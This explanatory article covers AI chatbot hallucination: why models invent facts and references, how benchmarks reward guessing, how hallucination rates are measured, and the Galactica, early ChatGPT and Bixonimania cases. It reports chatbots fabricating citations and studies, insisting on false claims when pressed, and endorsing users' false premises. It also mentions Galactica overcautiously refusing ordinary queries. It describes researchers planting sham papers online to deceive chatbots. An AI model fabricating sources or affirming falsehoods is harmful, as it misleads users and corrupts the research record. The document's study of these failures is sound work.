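# False medical, scientific and historical answers from AI chatbots, and what they do to the research record

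## Why chatbots state false things, and how science checks its sources

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in fluent prose, and their answers on well-known matters are mostly right. But a chatbot sometimes describes a drug interaction that no study has found, or supports a true claim with a journal article that doesn't exist, in the same tone it uses for everything else. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. The word is a loose metaphor, since nothing in the program resembles human perception. People also paste chatbot text into papers, official reports and letters to archives, and the next reader may take the errors for part of the record.

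### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pretraining adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it gives a high probability to the tokens that actually follow. To write, the model computes a probability for every token it could add, picks a likely one, appends it and repeats. Developers turn a language model into a chatbot through a second stage, post-training, in which they steer it towards useful answers, partly by having people rate them. None of these steps involves consulting a record of facts unless developers also connect a search tool.

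Thousands of documents in a model's training text name Paris as the capital of France, and each one makes the model more likely to give that answer. A rare fact may appear in only one document, and it is often arbitrary, in the way that no rule leads from a person's name to their birthday. An exact reference combines several such arbitrary facts (authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages) in a regular format that appears millions of times in the training text. A model therefore reproduces the format of a reference far more reliably than its contents. If a model got each of those six elements right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all six right only about 53% of the time.

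In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots about their first author, Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong openly available model, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They then asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation and got three different titles, each plausible for a computer scientist but none correct. They note that chatbots seldom make such errors about Einstein's birthday.

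Their explanation starts from an easier task than writing. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and sort it. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a fixed threshold, and as an error if not. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − miscalibration

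The two subtracted terms are usually small. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one. The other is miscalibration, the mismatch between how much probability the model puts on statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to drive it towards zero. The result therefore depends mostly on the sorting term. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns that let them sort good spelling from bad. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person is absent from the training text, even a very capable model can't tell the true date from the false ones.

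For facts that follow no pattern, the proof gives a minimum error rate that can be estimated from the training text. After pretraining, the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear in the text exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, perhaps in an obituary, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. When many items have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, provides experimental evidence in the same direction. It treats it as well established that models fabricate information more often about concepts that are rarer in the training text, and finds that models behave on invented concepts much as they do on rare real ones.

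Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Their lower bound on the error rate applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Post-training could in principle teach the model to abstain, by saying it does not know or by declining to guess. In the second half of their paper, they ask why it has only partly done so.

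### Why a guess pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were 2%. If wrong answers lost points, abstaining could score higher when the chance of being right was low enough.

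| Points lost for a wrong answer | "I don't know" | Guess with a 20% chance | Guess with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | −2.2 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 0 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

Over a whole test, guessing can change which model ranks first. Two models might each be able to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses at them with a 20% chance of being right each time, which on average adds 8 right answers and 32 wrong ones. An ordinary leaderboard, which counts only right answers, ranks the guesser first, 68 to 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the model that abstains ranks first, 60 to 36.

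Developers compete on such leaderboards, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this competition makes hallucination persist through post-training. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit under a rubric that could still rank an honest abstention below a fair answer containing hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how the people whose preferences guide post-training also often favour a confident, fluent answer over a hedged one, so a plausible fabrication can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues also reprint an older OpenAI measurement in which GPT-4's stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its actual success rate closely after pretraining, but less closely after post-training.

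They propose changing how the main tests are marked instead of adding more specialised tests for hallucination. Each question would state a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula) and 9 at 90%. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold, as the table's last column shows for a guess that is 80% likely to be right.

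This account of the incentives is hard to fault, but the claim that they cause false answers rests on a proof and a survey of tests. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under both marking schemes and compare the results. Other evidence suggests that incentives don't explain the whole problem. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) study errors that models make even though they hold the knowledge needed for the right answer. In one example, the model has to choose between the musicians Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question describes someone associated with Warner Bros. Records but *not* with the act All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton. Both men fit the record label, but the training text may link it so much more strongly to Clapton that the link overrides the word "not".

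To test that idea, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and facts, further trained three small models on them and varied how often one of the facts appeared. The more often a fact appeared in training, the more each model's later answers favoured the person attached to it, though the effect was slight in one model. A model can make this sort of error confidently and repeatedly. Giving credit for "I don't know" does little to prevent it, because the model shows no sign of uncertainty. Tong and colleagues therefore distinguish four sources of error: missing knowledge, wrong knowledge absorbed in training, distracting words in the question and unstable reasoning. They find that a method good at detecting one kind of error is often poor at detecting another.

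### Four kinds of error

For someone reading an answer, the cause is out of sight, and a different division is more useful.

A false fact is an incorrect statement about the world, such as the wrong year for a battle or the wrong dose of a drug. Anyone with a reliable source can check it.

Chatbots sometimes state false things because they accept a false premise in the user's question. For example, a user asks why a treaty collapsed when no country ever signed it, and the chatbot gives three reasons. Each sentence may sound like ordinary history, and the user is least likely to look for the mistake in their own question. *PhantomBench* deliberately uses invented concepts to exploit this weakness. Any confident description of an invented concept is wrong, so the testers don't need an expert to identify the error.

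A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. It may name real researchers in the right field and a real journal, which makes it look genuine to a specialist skimming the list. Searching for the exact title usually exposes it. Automatic checking is less decisive because a program that compares references with a database can only report which ones have no match. A genuine reference may fail to match because it is misspelt or because the database does not index an old book or a small journal. If the program flags a genuine reference as fabricated, that is a false positive.

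An unsupported citation refers to a real work that does not support the claim it is cited for. Automatic checks that the work exists cannot catch this error, so someone has to read at least the relevant part of the work and compare it with the claim.

One answer can contain all of these errors. They need different remedies, so a developer who eliminates one may leave another as common as before.

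### What retrieval changes

Many chatbots now use retrieval, which means they look up documents, for example by web search, before or while answering, instead of relying on what the model learned in training. Retrieval helps most with rare facts and exact references, where pretraining is weakest, because the program can copy a title and page number from a document rather than generate them from probabilities. The user also gets a link to follow.

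A chatbot that can search can still go wrong in several ways. It may not search at all. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) observe in *AA-Omniscience* that a model that judges its own limits poorly may use tools when it does not need them and ignore them when it does. They add that searching well takes some prior knowledge, such as what an abbreviation stands for. The search may also turn up a page that is wrong, and retrieval alone does not distinguish careful sources from careless ones. The model may then misreport what it found and give a working link to a source that does not support its claim, which is arguably harder to notice than an invented title. Where the search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better than an abstention under marking that does not penalise wrong answers. This is one reason Kalai and colleagues give for why their analysis covers models with search.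 Later sections report how often chatbots still invent references, with and without search.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ severalfold even when all are correct, because they are shares of different things. One example comes from AA-Omniscience, a test described by Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The test originally consisted of 6,000 difficult questions from business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Models get no search tool and are told to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

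Three figures come out of this. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions, which amounts to the one-point penalty in the table above. The hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines in the same way on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page, is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

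The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did *not* get right. It describes how a model behaves when it lacks the correct answer, but does not measure how often that happens.

On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 67.2%, the highest the firm had then measured, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not get right, so it does not mean that nearly three in four of all its answers were wrong. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 got about 67 right and answered 72.6% of the other 33 incorrectly, which makes about 24 wrong answers. That is about 24% of all the questions and 26% of those it attempted.

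The next table shows the wrong answers calculated this way for several models. The 2025 results come from Jackson and colleagues, and the later ones come from Artificial Analysis's pages.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, per 100 questions | Partly right or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 26% | 22 | 62 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39 | 81% | 49 | 12 |
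| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 65 | 64% | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67 | 73% | 24 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026, revised questions) | 79 | about 57% | 12 | 9 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, left most questions unanswered. Its hallucination rate is little more than a third of Fable 5.1's, but the two gave almost the same number of wrong answers because Haiku had many more chances to go wrong. Which model is better depends on the use. Someone who will check every answer anyway gains more from Fable 5.1's 67 correct ones. For someone who will check none, the ratio of right to wrong answers matters, and Haiku gave more wrong answers than right ones even though it left so many questions unanswered. In the closer comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the newer model attempted more questions and gave roughly two more right answers and two more wrong ones per 100, which left the net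 score unchanged.

Fable 5.2's results come from a newer version of the test. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, and added new ones, which lowered most models' scores. Fable 5.2 still reached 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which leaves about 12 wrong answers per 100. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4%, so whatever its accuracy, it gives no more than about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks just behind it on hallucination rate, at 8%, which shows that a model can decline to answer without knowing much. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the net score. A program that declined every question would score zero, which in 2025 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

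Models have improved quickly since then, and marking may have contributed. When the test appeared, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, though all had been told to abstain when unsure. Artificial Analysis now includes the test in its general ranking of models, with 10% of the total weight on accuracy and 5% on avoiding hallucination. This is a modest version of what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since a developer can raise a model's rank on a prominent leaderboard by making it abstain. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in the ranking partly to lower hallucination.

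These numbers do not measure how often chatbots make errors in everyday use. The test's makers tried the questions on leading models and kept those that were hard enough. The questions ask for a short exact answer, such as a name or a date, and the models answer without search. People who ask ordinary questions with a search tool will see fewer errors, but those who ask for ten references on an obscure topic with search switched off may well see more.

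### What references are for, and who checks them

A reference in a scholarly paper credits earlier work and, more importantly here, shows the reader where to check a claim. Few papers prove everything they rely on. A clinical article may take the usual dose of a drug from one study and the frequency of a side effect from another, so its conclusion is only as reliable as those two studies and its reporting of them. Later papers then build on that conclusion. Research integrity, meaning that research is honest and checkable, depends on readers being able to follow each reference to a real source.

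Most journals send a manuscript to peer reviewers before publication, typically two or three specialists who work without pay. They judge whether the method suits the question, whether the data support the conclusions and whether the authors have overlooked important work. They seldom look up every entry in a list of fifty references, and few journals ask them to. Reviewers will notice a strange claim about a paper they know well, but they tend to accept an unfamiliar title by a familiar name, assuming nobody would invent it. Publishers' software checks the format of references and tries to link each one to a database, but a link can be missing for many innocent reasons. Preprints, which authors post publicly on servers such as arXiv or bioRxiv before peer review, usually get only a brief screening.

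A journal has a few ways to repair the record after publication. A correction amends an error without changing the main findings. An expression of concern warns readers during an inquiry. A retraction formally withdraws a paper, which normally stays online with a notice so that people who have relied on it can learn what happened. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, says the purpose of retraction is to correct the literature, not to punish authors. Editors decide whether one invented reference calls for a correction or a retraction, and they have reached different decisions.

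Citations were unreliable long before chatbots. In 2003 Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury, of the University of California, Los Angeles, examined misprints in citations of a famous physics paper. The same wrong page numbers recurred, which suggested that authors were copying references from one another's lists. They estimated that only about a fifth of those who cite a paper have read it. Researchers have also cited works that do not exist. The publisher Elsevier once gave authors a made-up article, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer and others, as a sample of reference formatting. In 2017 the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing reported that several hundred publications had cited it, many apparently because their authors had left the sample in the template.

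Any count of fabricated references in recent papers therefore has to allow for human carelessness. The older errors are easier to find, because authors copied the same reference to Van der Geer's article over and over, and one search finds every paper that cites it. A chatbot can make up a new title for each request, fitted to the topic and attributed to people who work on it, so each needs its own search.

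## Galactica and ChatGPT in 2022 and 2023: invented science and pseudoscience

On Tuesday 15 November 2022, Meta put a language model called Galactica on a public website. Visitors could type a prompt and get a literature review, a wiki article, lecture notes or an answer to a question. By Thursday Meta had taken the demo down. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November. Within days its users were collecting similar errors, but OpenAI left it running.

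### What Meta built Galactica to do

In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) at Meta set out to address information overload in science. In May 2022 researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to arXiv, and nobody can read everything even in one field. Search engines find papers but don't combine their contents. The team proposed storing scientific knowledge in a language model, which could then write reviews, suggest references and connect distant results.

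Galactica's developers expected carefully chosen training text to help. The model's 106 billion training tokens came mostly from 48 million scientific papers, whereas other developers used huge, largely unfiltered collections of web pages. The team also put special markers around each citation in the training text, so that a user could write a sentence, add the opening marker and have the model fill in a reference. Galactica generated the title and author like any other text, without looking anything up.

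The largest version of Galactica named the expected paper for 51.9% of 644 machine-learning concepts and 69.1% of 110 concepts from other fields, compared with 30.9% and 17.3% for the best search program in each test. When the team removed references from real papers and asked the model to restore them, it got 36.6% right, compared with 8.2% for the best search program. Taylor and colleagues could fairly say that the model beat search. But the accuracy score counts all wrong answers the same, even though the model may return a paper that doesn't exist and a search program returns only real ones.

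Taylor and colleagues are fairly frank about such risks in the paper. They mention hallucination, report a bias towards popular papers and describe a way of verifying outputs as "critical for production applications". On TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about health, law and other subjects on which people often hold false beliefs, the largest Galactica model scored 26%, compared with 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM, two general models of the time. Because Galactica's training text was carefully chosen, Taylor and colleagues concluded that bad data alone could not explain why language models do poorly on the test.

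### The false articles and the withdrawal

On launch day, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that "Galactica will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything" (quoted in Hasnain's link log). But Galactica's website warned that language models are prone to hallucinate.

Some users set out to embarrass Galactica. One got it to write a wiki entry about a fictional research paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass", according to *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022), an Ars Technica report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Gizmodo described a Galactica article on linguistic prejudice that falsely stated that Black people have no language of their own, and a false account of Stanford researchers building software to find gay people on Facebook. Galactica could also refuse too many queries. The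 computer scientist Willie Agnew found that it returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of automatic filters.

The more damaging tests came from people who used Galactica as Meta intended. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew and found that every answer was wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative". He worried that such text would be hard to tell from real science and could bring in "an era of deep scientific fakes". Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because Its Broken and Terrible* reports that some of the citations credited real authors with papers that did not exist.

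In its first statement, Meta thanked people for their feedback and said it was pausing the demo, though researchers could still get the models. LeCun blamed the users: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" His charge of misuse fits the crushed glass example but not Black's experiments. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Futurism's *Language Moron*, blamed the output: "It prevaricates. A lot." Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), in *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, likewise attribute the withdrawal to hallucination and underwhelming performance.

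A year later Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, gave a different account in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). She said that people had mistaken Galactica, a research project, for a product, and that Meta withdrew the demo so that nobody would be misled into using it. She added that nobody was meant to write papers with it, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's tweet. She also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. The TruthfulQA scores support this only slightly, if at all. The three smallest versions, trained on the same scientific text, scored 19%, no better than BLOOM.

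### ChatGPT's early answers

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it acknowledged that the program wrote plausible but false answers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. The program still had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, according to VentureBeat. Both ChatGPT and Galactica carried warnings, so a warning can't explain why only ChatGPT survived. The more likely reason is that Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for scientists, and invented sources defeat the purpose of such a tool.

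On 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's launch, Benj Edwards of Ars Technica reported an exchange about "Harold Coward's idea of dynamic canonicity". Coward is a real scholar of religion, but the idea was made up. ChatGPT attributed to him a book, *Dynamic Canonicity: A Model for Biblical and Theological Interpretation*, which supposedly argued that religious principles are always changing. The book does not exist, but ChatGPT continued to say it did when the user pressed the point.

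A day later, a user told ChatGPT that scientists had recently discovered that churros, a fried-dough pastry, were ideal tools for home surgery. ChatGPT cited a supposed study in the journal *Science* that found the dough could be shaped into instruments for hard-to-reach places and that its flavour calmed patients. *Science* published no such study, and soft, greasy dough is useless for cutting or holding tissue. Alex Kantrowitz in Slate and Marcus, in *How come GPT can seem so brilliant one minute* (2022), both wrote about surgical churros on 2 December. Marcus credits a reader called Rtombs and quotes another invented claim, that the churro's "compact size" gives surgeons more precision.

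Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, published the dinosaur example in Harvard Business Review on 14 December. Asked for proof that dinosaurs had built a civilisation, ChatGPT described fossil remains of dinosaur tools and added that some species had made "primitive forms of art, such as engravings on stones". Palaeontologists have found no such tools or engravings. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, and the dinosaurs, apart from birds, died out about 66 million years ago.

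In the most careful of these tests, Teresa Kubacka, a data scientist in Zurich with a doctorate in physics, checked whether ChatGPT could tell real phenomena from invented ones. She asked it about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", which she had made up using real terms. An electromagnon is a magnetic wave in a crystal that an electric field can set off, and "cycloidal" describes one way in which magnetic moments line up. ChatGPT gave an answer with citations that was so specific and plausible that Kubacka checked whether the phenomenon was real, according to *A new AI chatbot might do your homework for you*, an NPR report carried by WHYY. The citations named well-known physicists, but the publications did not exist.

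Invented sources soon appeared in answers to contested questions. In January 2023 the publishing consultant Phil Davis wrote in *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, that ChatGPT had made up a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Unlike the user who asked about Coward, Davis got an admission and repeated apologies, which he found "merely performative". A few months later Futurism reported that ChatGPT had invented whole research studies on how access to guns does not raise the risk of child mortality and cited them to journalists at USA Today.

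Some of the early errors occurred without any attempt to trick the model. For a December 2022 article in Discover, Mark Zastrow asked ChatGPT readers' astronomy questions. In one answer, it added unprompted that a black hole's gravity generates its strong magnetic field. Gravity does not generate magnetic fields, and the strong fields near black holes come from the hot gas around them.

### How a false premise works

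The question "What proof is there that dinosaurs built a civilisation?" assumes that the civilisation existed, which "Did dinosaurs build a civilisation?" does not. Linguists call this kind of built-in assumption a presupposition. In ordinary human writing, people who ask for proof of something are usually asking about something real, and the reply usually supplies the proof. A model trained to continue text in the likeliest way may therefore offer evidence of a dinosaur civilisation instead of correcting the assumption.

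The model then has to produce details, and it takes them from the kind of text the question resembles. News reports of a medical discovery usually explain why a method works and name a journal, so the churro answer did both, and physics explanations cite physicists. In each case the user supplied one false statement and received several more, which made the first look better supported.

Marcus calls this pastiche. He thinks the model groups churros with other small objects, such as forceps, and then applies to churros a sentence that is true of forceps. He was disagreeing with the linguist Emily Bender, who had put more weight on chance. Marcus is right that chance alone would not produce fluent, relevant paragraphs, though he inferred the mechanism from the answers without examining the model. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers who had examined the inside of their own model, Claude, reported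 that it has circuits that make it decline to answer by default, and that recognising a familiar name can switch them off even when the model has little information about the person. Harold Coward's name may have had a similar effect on ChatGPT, though nobody has tested that.

Kubacka and the churro prankster knew that their premises were false, but a person who believes a false premise gets the same elaboration without that reason to doubt it. Later researchers also made things up to test chatbots, as in *PhantomBench* and the case of Bixonimania, an invented disease.

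### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) measured how much the wording of a question matters. It used about 13,000 claims already labelled true, false or mixed: 10,418 based on Wikipedia, 1,945 about health and 693 from scientific research. Each claim had five queries. For the dinosaur civilisation, the mildest would ask neutrally whether it existed. The second would hint that the user believes in it, the third would refer to the evidence as if it were known, the fourth would request a supporting article, and the fifth would demand one with citations.

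A second language model classified each answer as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. It scored 0.93 out of 1 when the researchers checked it against the majority verdict of three people on 397 answers. They ran each model with and without "reasoning", where the model writes intermediate steps before it answers. The table shows the share of answers that rejected a false claim, averaged over all five kinds of query.

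| Model | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% |

Even with reasoning, the models left between 26% and 42% of false claims unchallenged. In some of these cases, the answer was neutral rather than supportive. When the user demanded an article with citations, the share rose to between 37% and 70%, depending on the model.

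Part of the improvement may come from models rejecting more claims of every kind, true or false. With reasoning switched on, Qwen 3 8B rejected more false claims, but the share of true claims it accepted fell from 76.8% to 69.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash got better at both rejecting false claims and accepting true ones, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking premises badly also makes a system's answers to questions in general worse.

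Sathyanathan and colleagues then read 240 answers in which two of the reasoning models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its intermediate steps, and in most of those cases small errors made while gathering evidence grew into a confident conclusion. In 43%, the models presented evidence selectively or misrepresented facts. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, almost always where the user had asked for an article or demanded citations. The churro answer also contained a study made up to support the user's claim.

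These figures don't measure how often the models fail on pseudoscience. About four-fifths of the claims came from a game that rewarded players for writing statements that would fool other people, so many are subtle distortions of a Wikipedia article and much harder to spot than surgical churros. Language models wrote most of the queries. The researchers tested the models as they stood in December 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

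Peter Gostev of Arena.ai, a platform that ranks AI models, tests how often models give serious answers to nonsense questions, such as one about the "per-ingredient creativity score" of a pasta recipe. Sabine's newsletter reports that Claude did much better than the other models and that all of them had improved with newer versions. Models can also miss false premises in questions about images, such as a mention of an object that isn't in the picture. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorted such questions into thirteen types and found that models that handle images still struggled with them, though extra training helped considerably.

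A chatbot's accuracy can also depend on the tone its developer trains it to use. In a 2025 preprint, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to answer more warmly and compared them with the originals. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and their errors included promoting conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

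### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The same technology can counter false beliefs. Every reasoning model in the table rejected more than half of the false claims it was given, without being asked to check them.

In the best-known experiment on people, published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had them explain, in their own words, what they believed and why. One group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person had given, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with it. Among those who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

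Costello and his colleagues had instructed the model to argue against the theory, so the facts supported the case it was asked to make. A believer using a chatbot at home may instead ask it to write the case for the theory, with citations. The models in Sathyanathan and colleagues' study complied most often with that kind of request.

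## Bixonimania, a disease invented to test chatbots

Bixonimania is an eye condition that does not exist. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, made it up with her colleagues. In the spring of 2024 they published blog posts and two sham research papers about it online, where chatbots look for answers. Several chatbots later described the condition as real, as did three dermatologists in a peer-reviewed journal.

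Osmanovic Thunström teaches students of medicine and psychology how developers build language models. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that few of her students knew where the training text comes from. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has been copying web pages since 2007. She wanted a false claim that students could trace from a web page to a chatbot's answer, and a made-up word is easy to trace. She thought chatbots might pick up the word from the blog posts, but expected some filter to keep the fake papers out.

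### The planted documents

The team put its first post, "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", on the blogging site Medium on 16 March 2024. It sent both papers to Preprints.org, a free preprint server, which received Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues' *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. The other paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), took two days, from 4 to 6 May. All the named authors are fictional.

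The April preprint puts the prevalence of bixonimania at roughly 1 in 90,000 and describes a program that supposedly recognised the disease's pink eyelids in photographs with 92% accuracy. The May preprint describes a randomised trial in which 50 people spent up to 12 hours a day under a blue lamp. After four weeks the skin around their eyes was supposedly 15% more pigmented.

The team scattered clues through both papers, some of them for specialists and some for anyone.

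| Clue | Where it appears | What a reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The ending "-mania" | Titles and abstracts | Only psychiatric conditions have it |
| Lead author Lazljiv Izgubljenovic | Author lists | The name means roughly "lying loser" in Bosnian |
| "Blue light" of 500–700 nanometres | Both abstracts | That range runs from green to red |
| Skin types Q and Z | Abstract, May | The Fitzpatrick scale of skin types runs from I to VI |
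| "this entire paper is made up" | Results, April | Nothing |
| "Fifty made-up individuals" | Study design, May | Nothing |
| Money from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation | Funding, both | *The Simpsons* |

The plain admissions that the papers are fake are all in the body of the text, and neither abstract contains one. Tangermann wrote in the Futurism article *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that virtually anybody who looked through the papers would have spotted the ruse, which is true of anyone who opened them. The title of the May preprint includes the phrase "an RCT with an r-BS design", but a hurried reader could take "r-BS" for a statistical term. Someone who read only the abstracts, as people searching the literature often do, would have needed to know some optics or dermatology to spot the ruse.

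The reference lists mix real and fabricated works. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* cites a real 1998 paper by Yann LeCun for its image-recognition method. It also cites a case study of bixonimania in the *Journal of Dermatological Rarities*, which does not exist, and a web page that the team labelled "Fictional Reference".

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the team had talked to physicians, patients and anyone else who could help make the project as harmless as possible. The disease was mild, and in the April preprint most sufferers recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. But according to the same preprint, doctors often mistake bixonimania for conjunctivitis and vice versa, so a reader with an infected eye could have bought glasses instead of seeing a doctor.

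### What the chatbots answered

Chris Stokel-Walker first reported the story in Nature on 7 April 2026. The earliest answers he reported date from 13 April 2024, when Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light". That month, ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might mean they had it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. La Nación's *Inventaron una enfermedad y lograron engañar a la IA* (2026) reports that Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave the prevalence as one person in 90,000.

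On 13 April the team had not yet submitted either paper, so Copilot and Gemini can't have drawn on them. Only the Medium posts were online, and the first was four weeks old. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, so the two answers are unlikely to have come from training text, the route Osmanovic Thunström had set out to demonstrate. Web search is a better explanation, and she too mentions that chatbots now take in information from the internet as they answer.

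A third possibility is that Copilot had no source at all. The question "What is bixonimania?" falsely implies that the disease exists, and ChatGPT had answered Teresa Kubacka's question about an invented electromagnon at length, although nobody had planted any material about it. A model might write "intriguing and relatively rare" about any unfamiliar medical name. Perplexity's figure is much harder to explain that way because it matches the one in the April preprint's abstract.

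The chatbots' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. According to Smithsonian magazine, some answers came from questions that named bixonimania, and others from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström also tried describing symptoms alone. When she mentioned red or pink eyelids, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and said she spent a lot of time in front of a screen. Such answers are the best evidence that the planted documents had an effect, because the user never used the word. They also suggest that few patients would have come across the disease by accident.

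Later answers were more guarded. La Nación quotes Copilot as saying that bixonimania was not yet a widely recognised diagnosis, and Perplexity as calling it an emerging term. Both phrases still imply a real disease that medicine has been slow to accept. In March 2026 ChatGPT told Nature that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real, Tangermann reports. OpenAI said its models had become better at giving accurate medical information. Google said Gemini advises people to consult professionals on sensitive matters such as health.

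Nobody can usefully repeat the test now, because bixonimania has a Wikipedia article and wide press coverage, and a chatbot that searches for the word will find accounts of the hoax before any page that treats the disease as real. ChatGPT's sceptical answer in March is more interesting than any correct answer since, because it came before the Nature article. But ChatGPT reversed that answer a few days later, which suggests that its answers were not stable.

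### The citation in Cureus

Saumya Banchhor, Sanjeev Gupta and Aneet Mahendra, dermatologists at a teaching hospital in Mullana, India, published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* on 27 November 2024 in Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal from Springer Nature. Periorbital melanosis is the medical name for dark circles around the eyes. The three examined 250 patients and found that those with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, while those with mild ones averaged 3.1.

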